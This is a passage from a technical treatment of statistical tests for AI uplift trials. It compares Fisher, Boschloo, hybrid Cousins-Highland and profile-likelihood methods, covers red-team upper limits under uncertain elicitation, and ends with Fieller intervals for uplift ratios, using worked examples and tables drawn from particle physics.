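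Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, find similar gaps at a one-sided 2.5% level. With ten people per arm and true rates of 5% and 61%, Fisher's test has 65% power, while the unconditional tests they compare it with all have 81%. They also built their own test by having a computer search for the set of results that should lead to rejecting the null hypothesis to give the highest average power. On average, its power is about ten percentage points higher than that of Fisher's test with ten people per arm, but only one point higher with 150. Fisher's test is still popular, and Baas and colleagues found it in roughly a quarter or more of the comparisons of this kind on a large registry of clinical trials.

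Discreteness remains a problem for unconditional tests when the baseline is low. When both true rates are 10%, Boschloo's test also rejects in only about 0.5% of trials, because 20 people produce very few successes.

Searching over all baselines can also make the test needlessly conservative, because it includes baselines that are very implausible given the data. In 1994, Berger and Boos proposed searching only a confidence set for the baseline. The true baseline has a small probability, gamma, of falling outside that set, so they add gamma to the p-value to preserve the test's guarantee.

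Suppose that, in a trial with 100 people per arm, five succeed with the model and none without it. If outcomes are ranked by the simple difference in success rates, the p-value is largest at a baseline of 50%, where it is 0.26. But a baseline of 50% is hardly believable when only five people out of 200 succeeded. A 99.9% confidence interval for the common rate ends at about 8%, and searching only up to there lowers the p-value to about 0.13, including the added 0.001. That is still above the 0.030 that Fisher's test gives for the same data, because restricting the search can't fully make up for a poor ranking.

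In the running example, the refinement does not help. With five successes out of 20, the 99.9% interval for the baseline runs from about 3% to 64%. The worst-case baseline for Boschloo's test, 26%, is well within that interval, so the refinement only raises the p-value by 0.001. The benefit is greater when the arms differ in size. Baas and colleagues report power gains of up to 30% in unbalanced trials for one common ranking.

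### Whether to condition on the total

Statisticians have argued about whether to condition on the total since Barnard's proposal. Frank Yates argued for conditioning in a paper whose discussants, including Barnard, mostly agreed with him. His main argument was that the total carries almost no information about whether the treatment works, so it should only set the scale for judging the split between the groups. This is strictly true for Poisson counts. Cousins and colleagues quote the statistician Nancy Reid's remark that "there is no information on the ratio of rates from the total count".

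In pass-or-fail trials, the total number of successes across both groups carries some information about the uplift. If all 20 people succeeded, a fivefold uplift could be ruled out, because it requires a baseline of 20% or less. Fay and Hunsberger cite work by Herman Chernoff showing that the total carries little information unless the two rates are very far apart, as they are when the uplift is large.

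Another argument for conditioning is that it is odd for the strength of the evidence in one trial to depend on how the test would have treated a very different one. Boschloo's p-value of 0.076 is for a trial with five successes, but its calculation includes results such as ten successes against seven, 17 in total.

Random assignment also supports using Fisher's test. If the model has no effect on anyone, the same five people would have succeeded whichever arm they were in, and only the random draw decided how many of them got the model. The total number of successes is then fixed, as the test assumes, and the p-value of 0.152 is valid even if some participants are much more skilled than others.

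Critics of conditioning mainly object that the test loses power by treating the number of successes as fixed, when the evaluator fixes only the size of each arm. Yates replied that this loss matters mainly to people who fixate on a cutoff such as 5%, and that researchers should report p-values instead of accepting or rejecting. Physicists have had a similar dispute. *Frequentist Hypothesis Testing with Background Uncertainty* describes how Cousins dropped the conditioning and obtained better limits on the ratio of Poisson means. Cousins and colleagues later used the standard conditional test, but noted that it is more conservative at small counts.

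Yates's reply is weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations than for ordinary research. A developer does have to accept or reject, because the model either gets the stronger safeguards or doesn't. If the rule is a fixed cutoff, the developer needs a limit on how often the whole procedure gives a false alarm, and an unconditional test provides that limit while missing fewer real uplifts than a conditional one. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial that used an unconditional test. Fifty biology experts and 50 students took part, and half of each group used GPT-4 as well as the internet. Barnard's tests compared how many people in each arm scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task, and none of the differences was significant.

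Fay and Hunsberger recommend conditional tests for speed and, for power, unconditional tests that rank the possible results by Fisher's mid-p value. Speed hardly matters for a single trial with 20 people, so we would use the unconditional test for a pass-or-fail rule and report Fisher's p-value as well. The evaluator has to name the deciding test before seeing the data, because the tests can disagree. At the 10% level, the running example shows uplift by Boschloo's test but not by Fisher's.

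## Averaging over the baseline: the Cousins-Highland method

Exact tests avoid estimating the baseline by either fixing the total number of successes or taking the worst case over all baselines. The evaluator can instead calculate a p-value for each possible baseline and average the p-values, weighting each by how plausible its baseline is given the control arm's result. Physicists call this the Cousins-Highland method. It is also called the hybrid method because it averages a frequentist probability over a Bayesian distribution. *Upper Limits and Priors* (Linnemann, 2000) describes it as "how every physicist I know instinctively approaches this problem".

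Robert Cousins and Virgil Highland proposed the averaging in a 1992 paper, *Incorporating systematic uncertainties into an upper limit*. They were dealing with uncertain sensitivity rather than an uncertain background. They asked what a search that finds little or nothing can rule out when the experimenters are unsure how much their equipment would have missed. A red team, a group that tries to get harmful behavior out of a model, faces the same question when its attempts fail.

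### An upper limit after finding nothing

Suppose physicists look for a rare decay and see no events. They can't conclude that the decay never happens, but they can rule out high rates. Let s be the average number of events that the experiment would see, which depends on the decay rate and on the detector's sensitivity. By the Poisson distribution, the chance of seeing none is e^(−s). The 90% upper limit is the value of s at which this chance falls to 10%:

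e^(−s) = 0.10, so s = ln 10 = 2.30

Dividing 2.30 by the sensitivity gives a limit on the decay rate itself.

Now suppose the physicists only have an estimate of the sensitivity. Let the true sensitivity be ε times the estimate, and let s be the count they would expect if the estimate were right. The chance of seeing nothing is then e^(−εs). Cousins and Highland's step is to average this chance over a distribution for ε. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, the average is

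e^(−s + σ²s²/2)

Setting this to 0.10 and solving for s gives the new limit:

s = [1 − √(1 − 2σ² ln 10)] / σ²

At a relative error of 20%, the limit is 2.42, 5% above the original 2.30. The effect is small because overestimates and underestimates of the sensitivity largely cancel in the average.

Above a relative error of about 47%, the number under the square root is negative and the equation has no solution. The fault lies with the Gaussian, which gives some probability to negative sensitivities. These are impossible, and they make e^(−εs) grow without limit as s increases. A gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, always gives an answer:

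| Relative error of the sensitivity | 90% limit, Gaussian | 90% limit, gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 20% | 2.42 | 2.41 |
| 30% | 2.61 | 2.56 |
| 40% | 3.04 | 2.78 |
| 50% | None | 3.11 |

Cutting the Gaussian off at zero also restores a limit, of about 3.2 at a relative error of 50%. But the cut-off curve still gives weight to sensitivities near zero, where a search could miss almost any number of events. Linnemann found that this ruins fully Bayesian limits, which also put a prior on the signal, once the relative error passes about 20%. The talk recommends a log-normal distribution and a relative error under 30%. For moderate errors, the choice of distribution matters little in the hybrid method. Conrad, Botner and colleagues (2003), in *Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics*, found differences of only about 2% between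 Gaussian and log-normal results.

One version of the method made the limit tighter as uncertainty grew, which should never happen. In this version, Conrad and colleagues combined the averaging with a rule that ranks possible results by how well the tested signal explains them, relative to the best-fitting signal. *Comment on “Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics”*, by Hill, examines a case with two observed events and an expected background of six. As the sensitivity's relative error rose from 0 to 40%, the limit on the signal fell from 1.56 to 1.45. Hill traced the problem to averaging over the sensitivity for both the tested signal and the best-fitting signal. When Hill averaged only for the tested signal, the limit rose to 1.61 instead.

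### A red team that finds nothing

Suppose a red team runs a model 100 times on a dangerous task and it never succeeds. If the team got everything out of the model that anyone could, the 90% upper limit on the success rate is 2.30/100, or 2.3%. But an attacker might succeed more often with better elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that bring out what a model can do. Elicitation plays the same role as the detector's sensitivity in physics.

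If the team estimates that its own runs succeed half as often as a skilled attacker's would, the limit on the attacker's success rate is 2.30/(100 × 0.5), or 4.6%. A Gaussian relative error of 20% in that estimate raises the limit to 4.8%. So the weak elicitation doubles the limit, while the uncertainty in the estimate raises it by only about a twentieth more.

That small correction depends on a Gaussian of known width, which is hard to justify for elicitation. Conrad and colleagues describe how neutrino physicists estimate their detector's efficiency by simulating it, then vary the simulation's settings to see how much the estimate changes. A red team has no comparable simulation of a skilled attacker. The red team's errors are also likely to be lopsided. If the model needs one particular tool to do the task and the team didn't supply it, the sensitivity is close to zero rather than 20%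 too low.

A simple alternative to the Gaussian shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the elicitation was as good as the team believes and a 5% chance that it could never have brought out the capability. The chance of seeing no successes is now

0.95 × e^(−s) + 0.05

This falls to 10% at s = 2.94, so the limit is 28% higher than with perfect knowledge. If the chance of useless elicitation is 10% instead of 5%, the total always stays above 10%, and no 90% limit exists. Extra runs can't help, because they shrink only the first term. A red team that reports an upper limit should therefore also report its estimate of how much its elicitation brought out and the probability that the elicitation failed completely, which can't be read from a standard deviation alone.

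### Averaging over the control arm's result

The same averaging works for other nuisance parameters. Conrad and colleagues used it for uncertain sensitivities and for uncertain backgrounds, the equivalent of the baseline in an uplift trial. By 2003, physicists often used it to test for new signals.

In the running example, with one success in ten without the model and four in ten with it, the evaluator first needs a distribution for the baseline success rate p. A common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the trial. After one success and nine failures, Bayes's theorem gives a Beta(2, 10) distribution, whose density is proportional to p(1 − p)^9. In general, x_C successes in n_C control attempts turn a uniform prior into Beta(x_C + 1, n_C − x_C + 1).

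For each possible baseline, the evaluator calculates the binomial probability of at least four treated successes if the model adds nothing, then averages over the distribution. Dividing the baselines into four ranges shows where the average comes from:

| Baseline | Probability after 1 success in 10 | Average p-value in the range | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 30.3% | 0.004 | 0.001 |
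| 10% to 20% | 37.5% | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| 20% to 30% | 20.9% | 0.213 | 0.045 |
| Over 30% | 11.3% | 0.536 | 0.061 |

The contributions add up to 0.126 before rounding, about ten times the plug-in p-value of 0.013. Nearly half of the total comes from baselines above 30%, which have only an 11% probability. So the result depends heavily on the upper tail of the baseline distribution, where the control arm gives the least information.

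Averaging also removes the plug-in test's worst failure, which is to give a p-value of zero when the treated arm has one success and the control arm has none. With a uniform prior, the averaged p-value for that result is 0.48, and the evaluator needs four treated successes to reject at the 5% level if the control arm still has none.

The order of the steps doesn't matter. The evaluator can first average the binomial distribution over the baselines, which gives chances of 0.262, 0.276, 0.207 and 0.130 for 0, 1, 2 and 3 treated successes. The chance of four or more is again 0.126. Cousins and colleagues point out that the statistician George Box had advocated averaging first. Box started from a Bayesian prediction of the data and added a frequentist tail probability, while Cousins and Highland started from a frequentist calculation and added Bayesian averaging.

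### When the average equals an exact test

For Poisson counts, averaging with a uniform prior gives exactly the same p-value as conditioning on the total. Let μ be the number of treated successes to expect without uplift. With equal arms and one control success, a uniform prior on μ leads to a gamma distribution with density μe^(−μ). The average chance of j treated successes is

∫ [e^(−μ) × μ^j / j!] × μe^(−μ) dμ = (j + 1)/2^(j+2)

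where the integral runs over all positive values of μ. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are 1/4, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/8, which leaves 3/16, or 0.188, for four or more. The conditional test gave the same 0.188 from coin flips.

Coin flips also explain the match. The expression (j + 1)/2^(j+2) is the chance of getting exactly j heads before the second tail. Getting at least four heads before the second tail means that the first five flips include at most one tail, which is the event whose probability the conditional test calculates. Cousins and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, for any counts and any exposure ratio. The result surprised the physicists who found it. In *Measures of Significance in HEP and Astrophysics*, Linnemann compared many formulas on published data and noticed that these two always agreed. A graduate student, HyeongKwan Kim, then proved that the two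 formulas must agree.

A similar identity holds for pass-or-fail trials, but with a slightly different distribution. Averaging over Beta(x_C + 1, n_C − x_C), which here is Beta(2, 9), gives the same p-value as Fisher's exact test, 0.152, whereas averaging with a uniform prior gave 0.126. Beta(2, 9) is the distribution that a uniform prior would give if one of the control arm's nine failures were left out.

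To see why, give each of the 20 participants a random number between 0 and 1, and let a participant succeed if that number is below the baseline. Set the baseline equal to the second-smallest of the control arm's ten numbers. It then follows Beta(2, 9), and one control participant succeeds, as in the trial. At least four treated participants succeed exactly when the five smallest of all 20 numbers include at most one from the control arm. Any five participants are equally likely to have the five smallest numbers, just as Fisher's test assumes that any five are equally likely to be the successes, so the probability is again 0.152. Peskun (2016), in *Some Relationships and Properties of the Hypergeometric Distribution*, proves the identity algebraically for groups of any size.

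When the hybrid method matches an exact test, it has the same guarantee on false alarms and is equally conservative with small groups. With a uniform prior in a pass-or-fail trial, the method gives smaller p-values than Fisher's test, so it lacks that guarantee.

### Ruling danger out needs a different prior

The same method can test a threshold ratio R* if the evaluator multiplies each plausible baseline by R* before calculating the tail probability. With a fivefold threshold, Poisson counts and a uniform prior, the average probability of four or more treated successes is 0.80. This again matches the conditional test, so the uniform prior works for showing that a model exceeds the threshold.

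To rule out danger, the evaluator calculates the probability of four or fewer successes if the uplift is fivefold. The conditional test gives 0.60, but averaging with a uniform prior gives only 0.26, because that prior puts a lot of weight on high baselines. This is cautious when the evaluator wants to claim uplift, since a high baseline could explain the treated arm's successes. But it makes safety easier to claim, because a fivefold uplift from a high baseline would produce many successes, which makes a result of four or fewer less likely.

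A prior proportional to 1/μ, which favors low baselines, restores 0.60. Cousins and colleagues mention the same difference between the priors for confidence limits on a Poisson mean, where a uniform prior reproduces the frequentist upper limits and a 1/μ prior reproduces the lower ones. A developer who tests R ≥ R* with a uniform prior would therefore overstate the evidence that the model is safe.

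### How much the distribution matters

Even for the simple question of whether there is any uplift, reasonable priors give different answers in the running example:

| Prior for the baseline | Distribution after 1 success in 10 | Averaged p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane, proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)] | Beta(1, 9) | 0.054 |
| Jeffreys, proportional to 1/√[p(1 − p)] | Beta(1.5, 9.5) | 0.089 |
| Uniform | Beta(2, 10) | 0.126 |
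| Proportional to 1/(1 − p), which matches Fisher | Beta(2, 9) | 0.152 |

None of these is significant at the 5% level, and only the first two would show uplift at the 10% level. An evaluator who uses the hybrid method has to choose the prior before seeing the data, just as they would have to choose an exact test in advance.

Fully Bayesian analyses have the same problem. Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, analyzed a trial with 3 successes out of 18 in one group and 7 out of 12 in the other. The probability that the first group had the higher true success rate was 0.69%, 0.87% or 1.07%, depending on which of three common priors Howard applied to both rates. Fisher's test gave 2.42%. Howard also describes the statistician Patricia Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's p-value is itself a Bayesian probability under suitable priors. In an uplift trial, it is the probability that the model lowers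 the success rate, under a prior that favors high rates in the control arm and low rates in the treated arm. Howard nevertheless argues that Fisher's value is not too cautious for small groups. The common priors treat the two rates as unrelated, and even a mild belief that they are similar makes the Bayesian result more cautious.

Particle physicists usually represent the uncertain background with a Gaussian centered on the estimate and cut off at zero. For the running example with Poisson counts, one control success gives an expected background of 1 with a standard deviation of about 1. Averaging over this Gaussian gives a p-value of 0.076, less than half the 0.188 from the gamma distribution. The Gaussian's upper tail is too short, so it gives too little weight to high baselines. It also allows a baseline of zero, even though someone in the control arm succeeded.

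Physicists often convert a p-value to Z, the number of standard deviations that would leave the same probability in one tail of a Gaussian, so a p-value of 0.05 is a Z of 1.645. Cousins and colleagues warn that a Z greater than 1/f is unreliable, where f is the baseline's relative error. The calculation then relies on baselines more than twice the estimate. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, it treats these baselines as no less likely than those equally far below the estimate, which would be negative.

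For Poisson counts, f is about 1/√x_C. With one control success, f is 1, so any p-value below about 0.16 is suspect. A claim of significance at the 5% level would need at least three control successes, and a claim at five standard deviations, the physics standard for a discovery, would need 25. This is only a rule of thumb, but an uplift trial with novices and a hard task will often have too few control successes to meet it.

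### Whether the average means anything

Critics of the hybrid method object that it mixes two meanings of probability. To a frequentist, a probability is a long-run frequency. The true baseline is a fixed number, so *Frequentist Hypothesis Testing with Background Uncertainty* calls a distribution for it "meaningless in a frequentist formalism". A Bayesian accepts the distribution but may reject the tail probability, such as the chance of five or more treated successes, because it includes results that nobody observed. *Practical Statistics for the LHC* (2015) also objects to mixing the two meanings and adds that the method does not guarantee coverage.

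The mixture makes it unclear what a 5% error rate refers to. Conrad and colleagues distinguish two ways of repeating an experiment. If each repetition draws a new background from the distribution used in the averaging, the error rate is correct by construction, except for deviations that arise because counts are whole numbers. If the background stays the same, the error rate may be wrong. A developer who tests several models on the same task with similar people faces roughly the same baseline each time, so the second case is the relevant one.

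Cousins and colleagues acknowledge the conceptual problems but care more about how the method performs. They argue that anyone who reports a p-value makes a frequentist claim and can check it by measuring how often the method rejects a true null hypothesis. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (Cousins, 2018) describes this check as close to mandatory in particle physics, even for methods with Bayesian origins. A good result for one prior does not carry over to another. *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* reports that the averaging tends to be slightly too cautious, but that researchers had shown this only for a flat prior.

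Another defense of the method, that the approximation hardly matters when the nuisance parameter is well known, is weak for an uplift trial. *Open statistical issues in particle physics* (2008) describes the hope that chance variation in the main count will usually be much larger than the effect of the uncertain quantity, but with equal arms, chance in the control arm contributes as much variance as chance in the treated arm. Even a smaller uncertainty can matter when the required evidence is very strong. In an example from *Frequentist Hypothesis Testing with Background Uncertainty*, the background is about 100 events with a relative error of 5%. Averaging over a Gaussian requires 161 events for a five-standard-deviation discovery, while a fully frequentist calculation requires 167.

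For a pass-or-fail trial with a single control arm, we see little reason to prefer averaging to an exact test. The versions with a guaranteed error rate only reproduce the exact p-value, and the others must have their error rates checked. Averaging is more useful when the baseline has several sources of uncertainty. Linnemann notes that it extends easily to backgrounds with several components, even if their errors are correlated. For example, an evaluator might reuse a control arm from an earlier trial and adjust its success rate because search engines have improved since then. The standard exact tests account for the chance variation in the old control arm but not the uncertainty in the adjustment, whereas averaging can account for both.

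## Checking that a test has the error rate it claims

Before using the hybrid method or any other approximate test, an evaluator has to find out how often the test rejects when the model has no effect. For a pass-or-fail trial, a computer can calculate this rate exactly in under a second. The check matters most for profile likelihood, an approximate test popular in gamma-ray astronomy and particle physics, because that test works very well with large counts but can fail with small ones.

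### Refitting the baseline for each uplift

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. An uplift ratio alone doesn't have a likelihood, because the number of successes also depends on the baseline. Profile likelihood therefore pairs each ratio with the baseline that best fits the data at that ratio. Suppose the counts are Poisson, and let b be the expected number of successes in the treated arm without uplift. If the uplift ratio is R, the expected number of successes is R × b in the treated arm and tau × b in the control arm. The best-fitting b is then (x_T + x_C)/(R + tau).

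For the running example, with four successes against one, the refitting gives:

| Uplift ratio R | Refitted b | Probability of 4 and 1 | Relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.027 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.058 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.072 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.071 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.054 | 0.76 |

A ratio of 4 fits the data best, and the data are 0.38 times as likely under "no uplift" as under that ratio. The evaluator converts this relative likelihood into a p-value using Wilks' theorem (1938). In large samples, if the null hypothesis is true, −2 times the logarithm of the relative likelihood approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard Gaussian. Here the value is 1.93, and its square root, 1.39, is the significance Z. The one-sided p-value is half the chi-square tail, or 0.083, because chance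 produces an excess only about half the time, as *Discussion and guidelines on significance* (Cowan and Gross, 2009) explains.

Li and Ma (1983), in *Analysis Methods for Results in Gamma-Ray Astronomy*, put the whole calculation into one formula. With x for the total number of successes, it is

Z = √( 2 × [ x_T × ln( x_T(1 + tau)/x ) + x_C × ln( x_C(1 + tau)/(x × tau) ) ] )

Simulations of about 100,000 observations per setting showed that the test was satisfactory for values of tau from 0.1 to 10. Recalculating the significance of gamma-ray lines that other astronomers had reported showed that many of the original significance values were considerably too high.

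The formula assumes Poisson counts. A version for pass-or-fail trials uses binomial probabilities instead, and gives Z = 1.59 and a p-value of 0.056.

The method has a reputation for understating uncertainty because it uses only the best-fitting baseline for each ratio. Cousins suspects this reputation is undeserved and notes that no theorem shows whether refitting or averaging gives better coverage in small samples.

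### What goes wrong with ten people per arm

*Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods* (Algeri, Aalbers and colleagues, 2019) lists five conditions that Wilks's theorem requires. A small uplift trial clearly meets only one, that the null hypothesis is a special case of the alternative (R = 1 among all possible ratios).

The theorem also needs enough data. Li and Ma suggest more than 10 counts both on and off the source, and the running example has 4 and 1. The true parameters must lie well inside their allowed range, but the baseline for a hard task may be close to zero, the edge of its range. Different parameter values must make different predictions, but at a baseline of exactly zero, every uplift ratio predicts no successes. The statistical model must also be correct, and the Poisson version is only approximate when each person can succeed at most once.

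Control groups with no successes cause the most trouble. *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* adjusts the method for counts of zero by extrapolating from the limits for counts of one and two. Without this adjustment, the 90% intervals from one version of the method contained the true value less than 68% of the time for some parameter values.

Li and Ma's formula gives an unreliable answer when the control count is zero. With arms of equal size, two successes in the treated arm and none in the control arm give Z = √(4 ln 2) = 1.67 and a p-value of 0.048, so the evaluator would report uplift at the 5% level. The exact coin-flip test gives a p-value of 0.25, the chance that two fair coins both land heads.

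### The error rates physicists found

Cousins and colleagues compared the exact conditional test, the hybrid method with a Gaussian background, and profile likelihood on a 50-by-50 grid of values for the true background and tau. At each point, they added up the probabilities of all the pairs of counts for which a method gave a Z of at least 1.28, 3 or 5, which correspond to nominal error rates of 10%, 0.135% and about 1 in 3.5 million. Each sum is the method's true error rate, which they converted back into a Z to compare with the nominal Z.

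The exact test never produced too many false alarms, but it was very conservative when counts were small. Profile likelihood was also conservative at the smallest counts. At slightly larger counts it overstated Z by up to about half a unit, and the error shrank as counts grew further. The hybrid method overstated Z over a large region, by as much as two units when tau was very small.

The same error in Z matters more for stricter tests, because the Gaussian tail falls off faster further out:

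| Claimed Z | Claimed error rate | True error rate if Z is 0.5 too high | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 22% | 2.2 times |
| 1.645 | 5% | 13% | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.62% | 4.6 times |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 290,000 | 12 times |

Much of the physicists' concern about the hybrid method comes from the last row. Cranmer's *Statistical Challenges for Searches for New Physics at the LHC* simulated a search with a true background of 100 events and a tau of 1. A hybrid test with a nominal significance of five standard deviations had an actual significance of 4.2, so its false-alarm rate was nearly 50 times too high. The actual significance was 3.1 when the test ignored the background's uncertainty and 5.0 when it used profile likelihood.

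Evaluators rarely need evidence as strong as five standard deviations. At the 5% level, the same hybrid test would have a true error rate between 5% and 6%, by a normal approximation. A false alarm at five standard deviations typically requires a background estimate that is far too low. Physicists take the uncertainty as the square root of the count, so a low count also makes the estimated uncertainty too small, and the Gaussian's short upper tail adds to the problem. At the 5% level, a false alarm requires only a modest underestimate, and the Gaussian is accurate enough for that. Cranmer likewise warns that a method can perform quite differently for a 95% interval and a five-standard-deviation discovery.

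This reassurance doesn't extend to small values of tau. When tau is 0.1, each control count stands for ten background counts in the treated observation, so missing a few of them makes a large difference. Three of the test cases from Cousins and colleagues show how the methods diverge:

| Treated count | Control count | tau | Z, exact test | Z, profile likelihood | Z, hybrid with Gaussian | Z, uncertainty ignored |
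|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.66 | 1.95 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| 67 | 15 | 0.5 | 2.89 | 3.04 | 3.44 | 5.76 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.90 | 8.76 |

In the last case, the hybrid p-value is about a seventh of the exact one. With a true background of 100 and a tau of 0.1, the hybrid test's error rate is about 9%, not the nominal 5%. An evaluator with a small control arm therefore has reason to worry about the error rate even at ordinary significance levels.

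### Enumerating every possible trial

Published error rates can only suggest what to expect in a new trial, because they depend on the arm sizes, the baseline and the nominal level. The evaluator can calculate them for the planned trial before recruiting anyone:

1. Fix the size of both arms, the test and the nominal level.
2. List every pair of results (121 with ten people per arm). Calculate the p-value for each pair and mark the pairs that lead to rejection.
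3. Choose a baseline, give both arms that success rate, and add up the binomial probabilities of the marked pairs. The sum is the true error rate at that baseline.
4. Repeat this for a fine grid of baselines from 0 to 100%. The largest error rate is the test's size.
5. Repeat the whole calculation for other nominal levels, and plot the size against the nominal level.

To test a threshold ratio instead, the evaluator sets the treated arm's rate to R* times the baseline in step 3. For a fivefold threshold, the grid ends at a baseline of 20%. If the outcome is a score rather than a pass or fail, the evaluator can simulate trials but needs a model of how scores vary.

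For ten people per arm and a nominal level of 5%, the enumeration gives these true error rates:

| Test | Baseline 10% | Baseline 30% | Baseline 50% | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 23% | 12% | 9.7% | 25% |
| Profile likelihood, binomial | 9.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Profile likelihood, Poisson (Li and Ma) | 9.3% | 4.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Boschloo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Hybrid, uniform prior | 0.5% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
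| Fisher | 0.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Coin flips | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Both versions of profile likelihood have almost twice the error rate they claim, mainly because they reject when two people succeed in the treated arm and none in the control arm. The hybrid method with a uniform prior isn't guaranteed to stay within its claimed error rate, but it does here. With the Haldane prior it would fail badly, because after a control arm with no successes, that prior puts all its weight on a baseline of zero. A single treated success then gives a p-value of zero, as in the plug-in test, and the error rate at a baseline of 10% is again 23%.

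Recruiting more people doesn't correct profile likelihood's error rate if successes are still few. With 1,000 people per arm and a baseline of 0.13%, the expected number of successes is only 1.3 per arm, and Li and Ma's formula still has an error rate of just over 10%.

The plot in step 5 rises in jumps because the size increases whenever the nominal level passes the p-value of another possible result. For Li and Ma's formula with ten people per arm, one of the largest jumps is at a nominal level of 4.8%, where two successes against none become significant. Lowering the nominal level from 5% to 4.7% cuts the size from 9.7% to 4.4%. An evaluator who sees this before the trial can keep the simple formula and use the lower nominal level.

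Step 4 uses the worst baseline because an average over baselines can hide a serious problem. For example, if every baseline is equally likely, Li and Ma's formula has an average error rate of about 2.7%, well within the nominal 5%. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used such averages to check confidence intervals for language-model benchmarks. They drew true success rates at random and simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual large-sample 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For comparisons of two models, intervals based on Fisher's test were too wide, while Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage.

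The Bayesian result is less impressive than it looks because the main simulations drew success rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis used as its prior, which guarantees good average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the large-sample ones. These results are useful to someone who runs many benchmarks, but a developer who tests one dangerous task repeatedly needs to know the error rate at that task's baseline.

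### Thirteen p-values for the same trial

The methods so far give p-values from 0.013 to 0.188 for four successes in ten against one in ten:

| Method | Model for the counts | p-value | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Binomial | 0.013 | No |
| Plug-in | Poisson | 0.019 | No |
| Hybrid, Haldane prior | Binomial | 0.054 | No |
| Profile likelihood | Binomial | 0.056 | No |
| Boschloo | Binomial | 0.076 | Yes |
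| Hybrid, Gaussian background | Poisson | 0.076 | No |
| Profile likelihood (Li and Ma) | Poisson | 0.083 | No |
| Fisher, mid-p | Binomial | 0.084 | No |
| Hybrid, Jeffreys prior | Binomial | 0.089 | No |
| Hybrid, uniform prior | Binomial | 0.126 | No |
| Unconditional, ranked by difference | Binomial | 0.132 | Yes |
| Fisher, or hybrid with the matching prior | Binomial | 0.152 | Yes |
| Coin flips, or hybrid with a uniform prior | Poisson | 0.188 | Yes |

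Ignoring the baseline's uncertainty changes the p-value most. The profile likelihood test, which accounts for that uncertainty, gives a p-value more than four times as large as the plug-in test, which ignores it, in both the binomial and the Poisson versions.

Profile likelihood and the exact conditional tests give different results mostly because the data are discrete. Profile likelihood treats the evidence as continuous, whereas an exact test includes the full probability of the observed result in its p-value. Including only half of that probability lowers Fisher's p-value from 0.152 to 0.084 and the coin-flip p-value from 0.188 to 0.109.

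The Poisson assumption matters least. It raises the p-value by about half for the plug-in and profile likelihood tests, and by about a quarter for the exact conditional test.

The uplift is significant at the 5% level only under the two plug-in tests. It is significant at the 10% level by nine of the thirteen p-values, but of those nine, only Boschloo's is from a test with a guaranteed error rate.

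## Putting an interval around an uplift ratio

Many uplift trials grade each participant's plan on a rubric instead of recording a pass or a fail, so the uplift is a ratio of two average scores. In the trial Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants averaged 63% with the model and 25% without it, and the company reported an uplift of 2.53. Each group had eight to ten people, so both averages are uncertain.

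The control average matters more because it is the denominator. If the true control average were 12.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would double to about 5. If it were 37.5%, an equal error in the other direction, the ratio would fall only to 1.7. A good confidence interval for the ratio should therefore extend further above the estimate than below it.

### Fieller's method

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, traces the classic solution to a 1940 paper by Fieller, whose method avoids dividing by the control average. Let m_T and m_C be the two arms' average scores, and let s_T and s_C be their standard errors (the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of people). For any candidate ratio R, the evaluator calculates m_T − R × m_C. If R is the true ratio, this quantity averages zero over repeated trials. Because the arms are independent, its standard error is √(s_T² +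 R²s_C²). The 95% interval contains every R for which

|m_T − R × m_C| ≤ t × √(s_T² + R²s_C²)

Here t is a cutoff from Student's t-distribution, 2.12 for two groups of nine and 1.96 for very large groups. The method in effect tests every possible threshold ratio and keeps the ones that the data don't reject. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in R:

(m_C² − t²s_C²) × R² − 2 × m_T × m_C × R + (m_T² − t²s_T²) ≤ 0

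If the first bracket is positive, the interval runs between the two solutions of the quadratic. Its midpoint is the observed ratio divided by 1 − g, where g = (t × s_C/m_C)². When the control average is precise, g is small and the interval is nearly symmetric around the observed ratio. As the margin of error, t × s_C, approaches the control average, g approaches 1 and the midpoint grows without bound.

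The table uses Anthropic's averages of 63% and 25%, with a margin of 13 points on the treated average and different margins on the control average:

| Margin on the control average | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.9 to 3.4 |
| 10 points | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| 13 points | 1.6 to 5.4 |
| 20 points | 1.3 to 12.7 |
| 24 points | 1.2 to 63 |
| 26 points | 1.2 upward, with no upper end |

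A poorly measured control arm hardly moves the lower end of the interval around the uplift ratio, so the results can still support a claim that the model helps, but not a claim that the uplift is below a threshold, which depends on the upper end.

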